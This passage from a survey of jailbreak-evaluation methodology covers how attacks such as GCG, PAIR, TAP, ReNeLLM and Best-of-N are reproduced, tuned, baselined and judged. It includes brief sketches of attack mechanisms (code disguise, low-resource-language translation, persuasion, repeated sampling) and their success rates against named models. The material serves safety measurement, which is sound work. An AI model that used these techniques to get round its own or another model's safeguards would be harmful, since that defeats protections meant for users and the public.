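Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. On AdvBench requests against GPT-4o, the published success rates were 94% for TAP and 68% for SATA-MLM, but the rebuilt versions scored 86% and 88%. The paper attributes SATA-MLM's improvement partly to stronger retries, so the rebuilt program is a better attack than the original. It may be useful for testing a model's safety, but it does not reproduce the original attack.

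The procedure also corrected errors in only one direction. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another model looked for the cause and tried to repair the attack, but there was no similar step for attacks that scored too high. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. This raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the repairs it would have been around −1.5.

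The mean also hides a difference between attacks with and without original code. In the published table, the 22 attacks with code scored an average of about 2 points too high, and the 8 rebuilt from their papers alone scored an average of about 4.5 points too low.

The comparison is imperfect because three of those eight papers used human judges, while the reproduction used GPT-4o. But a separate test on five attacks supports the same conclusion. Their average success rate was 86.3% when the models could read the original code and 66.5% when they couldn't, compared with 77.0% in the papers. These five included the attacks with the largest gains, so the typical benefit of having the code is probably smaller.

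Papers often leave out details such as default settings, retries and the exact message format. A tester who rebuilds a rival attack from its paper alone should therefore expect a somewhat weaker version, and should ask the developers for the code or the missing details.

Even a matching success rate doesn't prove that a copy is faithful, because two errors can cancel out. The *Jailbreak Foundry* presentation describes further checks on a few attacks, such as confirming that 50 out of 50 generated inputs had the intended structure. Such checks take little effort and can find errors that don't show up in the success rate.

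### How much tuning is fair?

A faithful copy of an attack normally uses the settings its developers published, but those may suit a different target or budget. Changing them raises a problem that Hooker described in 1995. If an investigator tunes a new algorithm to do well on the test problems, should the rival be tuned too, and how much tuning would be comparable? Hooker considered asking every developer for a "vanilla" version with general-purpose settings. But no developer would deliberately choose settings that do badly on the accepted benchmarks, so even the vanilla version has already had an unknown amount of tuning.

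Hooker's own solution was to run many settings and study their effects. This works well for explaining an attack but doesn't show which settings to use in a ranking.

Hutter, Balint and colleagues (2013), in *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge 2013*, describe a more practical solution from a competition for programs that solve the satisfiability problem. Every program went through the same automatic tuning process with the same time budget. The organisers then tested the tuned programs on problems they had not used for tuning. The CSSC (2013) results page also lists each program's performance with its default settings.

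Jailbreak testers can follow the same approach. They should give each attack the same tuning budget, measured in the same unit as the main comparison. Tuning can easily take more target calls than the final test. Trying 50 combinations of settings on 30 requests, with 20 target calls per request, takes up to 30,000 calls per attack, whereas a final test on 200 requests takes at most 4,000. A tester who can't make that many calls could try five combinations instead. An attack with ten settings will get a less thorough search than one with two, but anyone who wants to use the attack will face the same difficulty.

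The tuning runs should also use the same budget as the final comparison, because the best settings for 20 calls may not be the best for 90.

Tuning an attack on the test requests exaggerates its success, because the setting that scores best is often just lucky. Suppose an attack has 20 possible settings, each with a 50% chance of success on every request. If the tester tries them all on 50 requests, the best will score about 63% on average, but on new requests it will score about 50%. An attack with more settings to try gains more from this effect.

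Tuning on separate requests avoids this problem. HarmBench reserves 100 for this, and Beyer and colleagues want every new test set to include a small development portion, though they would still require the full set for headline claims.

Automatic tuning reduces the influence of the tester's skill and enthusiasm, but it can still overfit. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent developed new attacks related to GCG. To compare them more fairly with 25 older attacks, the researchers tuned the older ones with a program called Optuna, which tried 100 combinations of settings for each attack on one model, with a fixed cap on computation. The tuned attacks kept improving on the tasks used for tuning but soon stopped improving on new ones.

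The agent's attacks did better on the new tasks, but the tuning was unequal even though the agent had also run 100 experiments. The agent could rewrite an attack's code and practised on three models, all of which were among the five in the main comparison. Optuna could only adjust settings and practised on one model, though it had 2,500 trials in total. Extra practice on the test models can't explain the whole difference, because the agent's best attack also won against a model that neither had practised on. It succeeded every time against that model, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned older attacks.

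Papers should report untuned results alongside tuned ones. Suppose tuning raises a new attack's success rate from 70% to 72% and its rival's from 50% to 71%. The untuned results are useful to someone who has no time for tuning, and comparing them with the tuned results shows that the new attack's main advantage is better default settings.

### Attacks with many variants

Some researchers think that choosing one setting for each attack is itself the problem. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers to report results for all the variants they tested, along with two new measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

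VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

where the mean is over all tested variants. It is 0 if every variant does equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests, using a single conversation per request. They combined three templates for instructing the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of conversation, which gave nine variants. The results against the open model Mistral 7B were:

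| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Template B | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Template C | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one template succeeds | 48% | 75% | 88% |
| Same, if successes were unrelated | 49% | 79% | 93% |

The best variant succeeded on 69% of requests and the average variant on 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69 ≈ 0.425. Union Coverage is 88%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the best single result substantially understates the danger, because different templates work on different requests.

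But the union also has a larger budget. It makes up to nine target calls per request, while one template with three rounds makes at most three. The 88% is the success rate of a larger attack that tries each template in turn, and it belongs at nine calls on the success-budget curve. A fairer comparison would run template C three times. Three runs would succeed on 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 97% of requests if every request had a 69% chance of success each time, but on only 69% if the same 69 requests succeeded every time. Maple and colleagues didn't run this test, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain comes from using different templates.

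As a rough check, the last row of the table gives the union calculated from the individual rates, assuming that success with one template is independent of success with another. For three rounds, this is 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 93%. If the templates specialised in different requests, the observed union should be higher, but it is slightly lower in every column. Some specialisation is still possible, because requests that are hard for every template also reduce the union.

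Operations researchers have encountered the same problem. They often compare programs with a "virtual best solver", an imaginary program that always picks the best available solver for each problem. They typically estimate its performance by running every solver once and keeping the best result. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this overstates its performance when any of the solvers is randomized, because keeping the best result rewards lucky runs as well as good choices.

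The VSM has a different weakness because the mean depends on which variants the researchers list. Six of the nine PAIR variants are shorter versions of the other three, so they mainly measure the effect of a smaller budget. Union Coverage is 88% with or without these six, but leaving them out raises the mean from 39.7% to 59% and lowers the VSM from 0.425 to 0.145.

The effect is larger for the other attack in the study, bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 variants on Mistral 7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 15.9%, giving a VSM of 0.80. They conclude that the best result overstates typical performance by a factor of five. But 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded, and any attacker would have abandoned those after a few trial runs. Among the six variants that share the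 best value of one setting, the mean success rate is 65.7% and the VSM is 0.19.

Maple and colleagues accept that the best result is meaningful and want to supplement it. They also ask researchers to state which variants they tested and report a success rate for each. Publishing each variant's result on each request would be even more useful, because readers could then calculate the union for any group of variants, which they can't do from success rates alone. The two summary measures are less useful for comparing attacks if the variants are chosen in different ways or the unions have different budgets.

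### Baselines that every comparison needs

A new attack should also have to beat the most basic baseline, which is the unmodified request sent to the target as many times as the attack is allowed to call it. If the plain request is sent only once, as in many papers, any attack that makes repeated attempts looks better than it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the baseline's number of attempts can matter by re-examining a large study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attacks on 160 requests. The attacks had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, which sent the request unchanged, had one. Against Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best attack on 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unchanged request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. Most of the 17 attacks had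 scored below 60%.

This result shows that a single-response baseline is inadequate, and that we can't tell from the original study how many of the 17 attacks were better than asking 50 times. It doesn't show that the best attack is only 5 points better than repetition, because the two studies used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and the attacks may not have used it. The requests also can't have been very difficult if nearly a third succeeded on the first try.

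The second essential baseline is simple random variation, and Best-of-N is the obvious choice. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a stronger test than plain repetition. It is also necessary when the target's temperature is zero, since repeating the same request should then produce the same response. Best-of-N is hard to beat, as it outperformed six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model in He and colleagues' HarmBench tests. That study didn't include the unmodified request, however, so we can't tell how much of Best-of-N's success came from the random changes and how much from repetition.

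Using both baselines separates these effects. Suppose that, with 50 calls per request, repeating the plain request succeeds on 40% of requests, Best-of-N on 65% and a new attack on 70%. Random changes add 25 points over repetition alone, and the new attack's more elaborate search adds only 5 more. If the attack also needs 50 calls to an attacker model, those 5 points may not justify the extra calls.

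The baselines need the same target settings, judge and budget as the attack. How many responses the plain request should get depends on how the tester scores GCG. If only the final string counts, GCG has one attempt, and so should the plain request. Beyer and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 counted a success at any of the 250 steps, so the corresponding baseline is 250 responses to the plain request, or one response to each of 250 random variations of it if the temperature is zero. If the budget is in FLOPs, the baseline for those 250 steps is nearly 12,000 responses, because a GCG step takes roughly 330 TFLOPs and a response roughly 7.

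## Selecting the harmful requests and the target models

A tester might claim that one attack beats another after trying both on 100 requests and five target models, but readers will apply the claim to other requests and to newer models. This is reasonable only if the tested requests and models resemble the ones the claim is about.

The choice of requests alone can reverse a ranking. He and colleagues tested Best-of-N and DeepInception, a set of eight fixed templates, against GPT-4o. Best-of-N led 54.5% to 34.0% on the HarmBench requests, but DeepInception led 65.0% to 57.0% on the JailbreakBench requests. The target, judge and call limits were the same in both comparisons.

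### Defects in the common test sets

AdvBench is very repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. (The GCG paper gives the total as 500, but the released file has 520.) In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench requests had a close match elsewhere in the set, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench. About 16% of its requests had close matches, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

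Less than 89% of AdvBench is redundant, since one request from each group of matches should stay. No agreed threshold separates a copy from a different request on the same topic. At a much stricter threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench requests still had a match.

Duplicate requests make one task count many times in the success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are copies of each other. Attack A succeeds on all 30 and on 35 of the other 70, while attack B fails on all 30 and succeeds on 50 of the others. A leads by 65% to 50%. If the tester keeps only one of the 30 copies, B leads with 50 of 71 requests (70%) to A's 36 (51%).

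Some requests in published test sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break 16 kinds of rule in AI companies' usage policies. Ten were meant to violate the rules on political activities. One clearly asked for something prohibited by the OpenAI policy that the study cited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the ten only ask whether the model can or will do something prohibited, and answering "yes" isn't the same as doing it. Yet Chu and colleagues had highlighted this category for its success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban.

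Even without an attack, the models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests. Requests that models already comply with raise the success rates of most attacks and make the attacks harder to tell apart.

Other requests are impossible to answer properly. Souly and colleagues found one that asks for a diagnosis based on "these symptoms" without listing any. Still others are harmful but easy to answer without a language model. Mazeika and colleagues took 20 requests from each of three sets and spent up to ten minutes per request searching Google for an answer. They found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and 55% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, but to none of the HarmBench requests that come with a passage of context.

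A jailbreak that produces easily available information shows that the attack can overcome a refusal, but not that it gives an attacker much help. Souly and colleagues nevertheless chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, because the responses are easy to check and safe to publish. A test set for measuring real danger would need harder questions, and few judges could grade the answers reliably.

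### Different subsets under the same name

Many researchers use only part of a test set. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and note that researchers often describe their selection poorly or not at all. Readers then can't check whether a new attack and the attacks it is compared with were tested on the same requests.

Even well-documented subsets can differ greatly. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) used a random sample of 50 of HarmBench's 400 text requests and reported both the method and the resulting mix. Thirteen of the 50 are requests for copyrighted text, and only three fall under general harm. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also used 50 HarmBench requests, but chose them after excluding both of those categories. *SEMA* (2026) kept HarmBench's standard requests and left out those involving copyright or context. All three report results "on HarmBench",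 but they measured success rates on different mixtures of tasks.

*ContextualJailbreak* selected 50 requests from 278 candidates using an algorithm that aimed to make every candidate as similar as possible to at least one chosen request. This avoids wasting calls on near-copies, and the paper argues that studying a small, focused set in depth is more rigorous than studying a larger, noisier one superficially. That is plausible if the discarded requests are mostly repeats. But the average over the 50 isn't necessarily a good estimate of the average over all 278, because one chosen request may represent fifteen others and another none. Weighting each chosen request by the number it represents would help.

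### How filtering can change a ranking

Researchers also filter requests by difficulty, which is risky if they measure difficulty using one of the attacks they are comparing. Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on 60 of 100 requests, including 36 on which both succeed.

| Requests kept | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 60% |
| The 60 on which A succeeded | 100% | 60% |
| The 40 on which A failed | 0% | 60% |

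The attacks are equally successful overall, but either filter produces a large gap between them. A well-meaning researcher could produce the last row by using an established attack to select a "hard" subset. If A makes random choices, running it again would make these results less extreme but not remove the bias.

Another common filter keeps only the requests that the model refuses when nobody attacks it. Souly and colleagues used it for all 313 of their requests. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, did the same for their core set after reviewing about 18,000 responses to requests from six earlier sets. They also removed requests that are too vague, requests that sound malicious but have a harmless answer, and requests set in an artificial scenario. They consider such a scenario part of a jailbreak rather than the request, because it already does some of what an attack is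 meant to do.

This filter makes sense because a jailbreak is supposed to overcome a refusal, but it can change how the attacks rank. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 plain requests and refuses the other 70. Attack C makes small changes to the wording and succeeds on all 30 of the first group and 20 of the 70. Attack D rewrites everything, which spoils some of the easy requests, and succeeds on 15 of the 30 and 30 of the 70. C leads 50% to 45% on the full set, but D leads 43% to 29% on the refused requests.

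D is better at overcoming refusals, while C is better for someone who attacks every request without first checking whether the model would refuse it. Reporting both results takes no extra calls if the tester has already run the plain requests as a baseline. The paper should also state which model refused the requests and how many times the tester sent each one, because a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

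### How test problems and algorithms select each other

In 1995, Hooker described a subtler bias that better quality control wouldn't remove. Test problems in operations research usually first appeared in a paper about a new algorithm. The paper probably wouldn't have been published if the algorithm had done badly on them, so the problems that became standard tended to be ones existing algorithms could solve.

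The standard problems then influenced which algorithms survived. An algorithm that was good at other problems would look weak on the accepted ones, and its developer might abandon it or fail to get it published. This bias arises even if every researcher reports results accurately. Hooker also doubted that anyone could recognise a representative set of problems, partly because companies keep many real ones private.

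Jailbreak research shares some of these features. AdvBench was released with GCG, and PAIR's developers selected the 50 requests later used for TAP. Test sets also supply the agreeing phrase that attacks such as GCG try to elicit. Beyer and colleagues found that nearly all of these phrases begin with "Sure, here", which some models rarely use. A model can therefore seem robust to GCG because it normally agrees in different words.

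### Data leakage

A test set becomes even less informative when developers train on it. *SEMA* trains its attacker model on a random 80% of AdvBench but, to match earlier papers, reports success on all 520 requests in most of its tables, so about 416 of the test requests were also in the training data. An attack that succeeded on 90% of the training requests and 70% of new ones would score 86% on the full set. The paper's HarmBench results are a better test of how well the attack generalises.

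Even scoring only the remaining 20% wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a random split of a repetitive set puts near-copies on both sides. Kononova and colleagues describe a similar mistake in optimisation. Researchers who train programs to choose the best algorithm for a problem often test them on shifted or rotated versions of the training functions. This can make the task so easy that the programs choose almost perfectly from a couple of measurements.

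Leakage into a target model can also distort the comparison. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin their answer to a harmless request with "Sure, here's". Many safety-focused models gave this opening an extremely low probability, most likely because their developers had trained them against similar phrases. This hinders GCG much more than PAIR, which relies less on such phrases. Developers also trained the R2D2 model to resist GCG, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR. A ranking based on R2D2 would therefore favour PAIR for reasons that may not apply to other targets.

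### Remedies from operations research

Hooker's remedy was to generate the test problems with a factorial design, with a group of problems for every combination of factors such as size and structure. A jailbreak tester could write each of 30 harmful tasks in four versions: short and vague, short and specific, long and vague, and long and specific. If one attack leads only on the long versions, length probably explains part of its lead.

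Generating many random problems does not ensure that they include the features that matter in practice. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but Hooker noted that practical problems with the same ratio vary wildly in difficulty, apparently because some of their structures almost never arise at random. A large set of requests written by a language model could similarly lack a feature that matters in real attacks.

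Instance space analysis, developed by the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and her collaborators, helps reveal such gaps. A researcher measures features of every test problem and uses them to place the problems on a two-dimensional map. The map is arranged so that the features and the algorithms' performance both change as steadily as possible across it. The region where an algorithm does well is called its footprint. Empty regions show what kinds of problem are missing, and the researcher can try to create problems to fill them.

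For jailbreaks, the features might include a request's length, topic and specificity, and how often the target refuses the plain version. Two attacks with the same average success rate might succeed on requests in different parts of the map, and knowing this would help someone who cares about one kind of request. However, the map's quality depends on the features, and 100 requests may be too few to draw reliable boundaries.

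Held-out requests, which developers can't see while designing their attacks, deal with leakage more directly. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new ones regularly, perhaps every quarter. One batch might be easier than another, so testers would need to run some older attacks on each new batch to compare success rates from different quarters.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Discussions of benchmarks often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that all search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

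For example, suppose there are three possible inputs and each one either works or fails, which gives eight possible patterns of success and failure. An attack that tries one input succeeds in four of the eight patterns, one that tries two succeeds in six, and one that tries all three succeeds in seven. The order of the inputs doesn't change these counts, even if the attack uses earlier results to choose its next input. Averaged over all patterns, PAIR would do no better than random guessing.

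The theorem therefore rules out a ranking of attacks that holds for every conceivable target, but some attacks may still be better than others against real language models. In most conceivable patterns, the result for one input doesn't help predict the result for a very similar one. Real models, however, often treat similar inputs alike, which is why searching can work.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a winning attack must lose against some model that people use. ReNeLLM had the highest success rate against all five of He and colleagues' main targets, on both sets of requests. Kononova and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that an algorithm's performance is meaningless without the context of the problems it was tested on.

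### Choosing the target models

Results can depend even more on the target than on the requests. He and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 96.0% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B but on 0.0% against gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The zero looks suspicious, as an earlier section noted, but the attack did much worse against gpt-oss-120b in all four versions of the experiment:

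| Requests | Attacker model | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | Mistral | 93.0% | 22.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 94.0% | 47.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 89.0% | 26.0% |

An average over targets can hide this kind of variation. Huang, Wang and colleagues scored each response by the share of a harmful-content checklist it contained. GPTFuzzer averaged 19.7% over five targets and PAIR 13.8%. But PAIR scored between 11% and 16% on every target, while GPTFuzzer ranged from 0.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 37.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR was therefore the better choice for attacking Claude, despite its lower average.

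Closely related models, like duplicate requests, can add little independent evidence. The five main targets in He et al. came from only two developers, Meta and OpenAI, so their average is weaker evidence about other companies' models than one would expect from five targets.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A target model that is too easy or too hard to jailbreak can't distinguish better attacks from worse ones. With up to 100 calls per request against Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack, Best-of-N, Rainbow Teaming and ReNeLLM all succeeded on between 95.5% and 99.0% of the HarmBench requests. Because of this ceiling effect, even a much better attack could gain only a few more points. A smaller call budget can reveal differences between these attacks. ReNeLLM needed an average of 2.5 calls per request against this model, compared with 27.4 for Best-of-N.

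A floor effect occurs when nearly every attack fails. Souly and colleagues found that few of their 17 jailbreaks worked against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2 70B, so they added Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behaviour. This suited their aim of testing whether judges could recognise harmful responses, but Dolphin would be a poor target for ranking attacks because it often complies with the plain request. Huang, Wang and colleagues instead excluded models that refused too rarely, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench.

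Averaging over targets doesn't help when most of them are too easy or too hard to separate the attacks. If two attacks score about 99% on one model and 1% on another, a third model of medium difficulty will largely determine which has the higher average. The tester can try a larger budget on the hard model. If the attacks still fail, the experiment can't rank them on that target.

### Will the ranking hold for the strongest models?

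Researchers often use small open models because they are cheap and don't change without notice. He and colleagues' test of newer models suggests that such rankings may not carry over to commercial ones. These are the success rates on JailbreakBench with up to 20 calls per request, or eight for CodeAttack:

| Attack | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
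| ReNeLLM | 96% | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 86% | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 60% | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Best-of-N | 33% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% |

CodeAttack averaged 81% on the two open models, compared with 45.5% for TAP, but on the three commercial models it averaged about 18% and TAP averaged 35%. ReNeLLM also beat TAP easily on both open models but lost to it on GPT-5 and Claude.

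Possible reasons are that commercial services use separate filters and that their developers have trained the models against well-known templates. A stronger model may be better at recognising a disguised request too, although it may also be better at following the complicated instructions that some attacks require.

The effect of a single attack component can also reverse between models. ReCode, an attack by He and colleagues, disguises requests as programming tasks. When they removed this disguise, the success rate fell from 85% to 49% on GPT-5 but rose from 46% to 57% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Claude, the share of calls that the service marked as filtered also fell from 40.4% to 15.1%, so the disguise may have been triggering the filter.

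By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models than the commercial ones in the table. Anyone who wants to rank attacks on these newer models has to test at least some of those models directly. If using them for the whole experiment is too expensive, a tester could develop the attacks on open models, then run the best ones and one or two that did poorly on a current model. Including the poor performers could show whether the ranking reverses on the current model.

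### The case for small test sets

Testing every request on every target takes a lot of processor time. Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes per input for GCG, so 400 requests take about 133 hours for each small target model, and 50 take about 17. Beyer and colleagues want larger test sets but acknowledge that these would make it harder for university groups to take part. Small sets let researchers test ideas quickly, and 50 requests can be enough to reveal a very large effect.

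They also cite research showing that 100 carefully chosen questions can reliably approximate a model's score on a general knowledge test of over 15,000 questions. This is encouraging, but a similar subset for jailbreaks would have to work for attacks invented after its developers chose the requests.

Beyer and colleagues reply mainly that small subsets often just shift work to other researchers. If every paper uses a different 50 requests, the next team has to rerun all the older attacks on its own selection. They want every new test set to include a small development portion, which would at least give everyone the same requests for quick experiments. Reviewers might come to accept results from this portion as sufficient, so Beyer and colleagues want the documentation to explain what each portion can support and reviewers to insist on the full set for important claims.

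### A procedure for choosing instances

1. **Define the population.** Specify the harmful tasks, the policy that makes them harmful, the languages and the kinds of target model. "English requests about cybercrime that all major providers prohibit, put to current commercial models" is specific enough for readers to judge whether the sample fits. Check each request against the policy, preferably with more than one reviewer. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the AdvBench team labelled its requests without outside reviewers and reported no measure of agreement.

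2. **Remove duplicates.** Use a similarity score to find likely copies and then read them, since the score can't tell a copy from a related task. Keep one request from each group, or keep them all and give the group the weight of a single request. Look for overlap between test sets as well. JailbreakBench took some of its requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so agreement between their results isn't fully independent confirmation.

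3. **Stratify.** Choose the number of requests in each category instead of leaving it to chance, and decide how much weight each category gets in the overall rate. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80% of cybercrime requests and 40% of misinformation requests, while B succeeds on 60% of both. A leads by 70% to 60% if cybercrime has three-quarters of the weight, and trails by 50% to 60% if it has one-quarter.

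4. **Separate tuning from testing.** Put whole groups of similar requests on one side of the split. Ask whether the developers of each attack, or of each target model, trained on any of the test requests. If they did, report those requests separately.

5. **Fix and publish the identifiers.** Do this before running any attack, and include the version of the test set, the seed for any random selection, and the reason for every exclusion. JailbreakBench gives each request a unique identifier, so a paper can specify its selection without reprinting harmful text. Record the exact version of each target model too.

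6. **Report results by category and by target.** Give each attack's success rate for every combination, along with the number of requests. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether one category or model is responsible for a lead. These figures are suitable for comparing attacks within a category. They don't show that a model is more vulnerable to one kind of harm than another, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, nobody has matched the categories for difficulty.

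## Checking that counted successes are real

All the success rates so far depend on a judge. Using the same judge for every attack doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may miss real successes or accept failures more often for one attack than for another.

Two numbers describe these errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed responses that it wrongly accepts. If an attack gets one response per request and really succeeds on a share α of the requests, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

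expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two equally vulnerable target models get different success rates. The arithmetic is the same for two equally strong attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

B appears 14 points stronger, although the judge is right about 80% of the responses to each attack. If the TPR and FPR were the same for both attacks, the expected difference would be

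ASR_A − ASR_B = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B).

If a judge's error rates are the same for every attack, it makes the gap between two attacks' success rates look smaller than it is, but it doesn't reverse their order unless it accepts failures more often than successes. If its error rates differ between attacks, it can rank the weaker attack higher even without that flaw.

A judge's error rates often differ between attacks, because attacks produce different kinds of response. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. A human annotator gave almost exactly the same labels as before, but HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12% for the originals. An attack that asks for fiction, such as DeepInception, could therefore look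 weaker than it is.

Huang, Wang and colleagues measured false positives on several types of failed response. When the target merely rephrased the request, HarmBench's judging method accepted 64% of the responses and StrongREJECT's accepted 17%. When the target misunderstood the request, the figures were 22% and 39%, so neither method was stricter across the board. (A language model sorted the responses into types, and a few contained some harmful information, so these rates are approximate.)

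### How false positives accumulate

Suppose an attack never succeeds, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of K responses to a request is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. The table shows the resulting ASR, along with the figures for a judge that is ten times as careful:

| Attempts per request | ASR if FPR is 1% | ASR if FPR is 0.1% |
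|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts would have an expected success rate of about 63%, compared with 1% for an attack that makes one, even if neither jailbroke anything. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers who report attacks with many attempts to account for the judge's false positive rate and, where possible, to check the accepted responses by hand.

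Real errors are not independent, because a target often gives nearly the same refusal many times, and a judge that rejects it once will probably reject it again. False positives therefore cluster on certain requests, and the total grows more slowly than in the table.

Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows, because the judge needs to recognise only one success per request. Measured per request, both the judge's TPR and its FPR tend to rise with the budget, so a tester can't use error rates measured at one call per request to correct a success rate at 100 calls.

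False positives can also lower an attack's real success rate. If the attack stops at the first response the judge accepts, and that response is actually a failure, it misses any real success it might have found with the rest of its budget for that request.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. The targets were three small open models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Three automatic judges scored the results:

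- Keyword matching accepts any response that contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A fine-tuned classifier, taken from the Generation Exploitation study, gives each response a risk score and accepts those above 0.5.
- A rubric-based judge, Qwen3-30B, follows StrongREJECT's instructions. Refusals score zero. It rates other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are, which gives a score of (s + c − 2) / 8, and it accepts those above 0.5.

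These are the average success rates over the three targets for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data and translates the response back. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 translated the request into English instead of answering it. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal.

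Persuasion, which rewrites the request with persuasive arguments, ranked seventh under keyword matching and first under the rubric. Some of these disagreements may reflect different definitions of success rather than scoring errors, but the study has no human labels for individual responses that would distinguish the two.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, all three judges reported a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, at a temperature of 0.8, the results were:

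| Way of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual check | about 42% |

Repetition probably did produce real successes, as expected from the discussion of baselines. But some of the accepted responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and the model appeared to fail on either half or all of the requests, depending on the judge.

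The study gives stronger evidence that judges disagree than that any one judge is right. Nobody had validated the rubric-based judge with this model, and the manual check relied on one author's subjective judgement. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment, and they tried the 100 responses on only one model. The attacks also had different budgets, so their success rates don't rank them fairly. The final judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive inputs and guided PAIR's search.

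### A human audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on a much larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks on 100 HarmBench requests against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were direct requests with repeated sampling, GCG, its variant GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. A StrongREJECT judge screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it accepted.

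The audit contains 6,642 labels, although one passage gives the total as 6,442. The research team produced 2,370 of them, and labellers recruited through a commercial platform produced the rest after passing a short quiz. They rated each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work in practice still counted as harmful if they were an attempt to comply.

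By this standard, only 1,437 of the responses that the screening judge had accepted, or about 22%, were harmful, and the rest were failures. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

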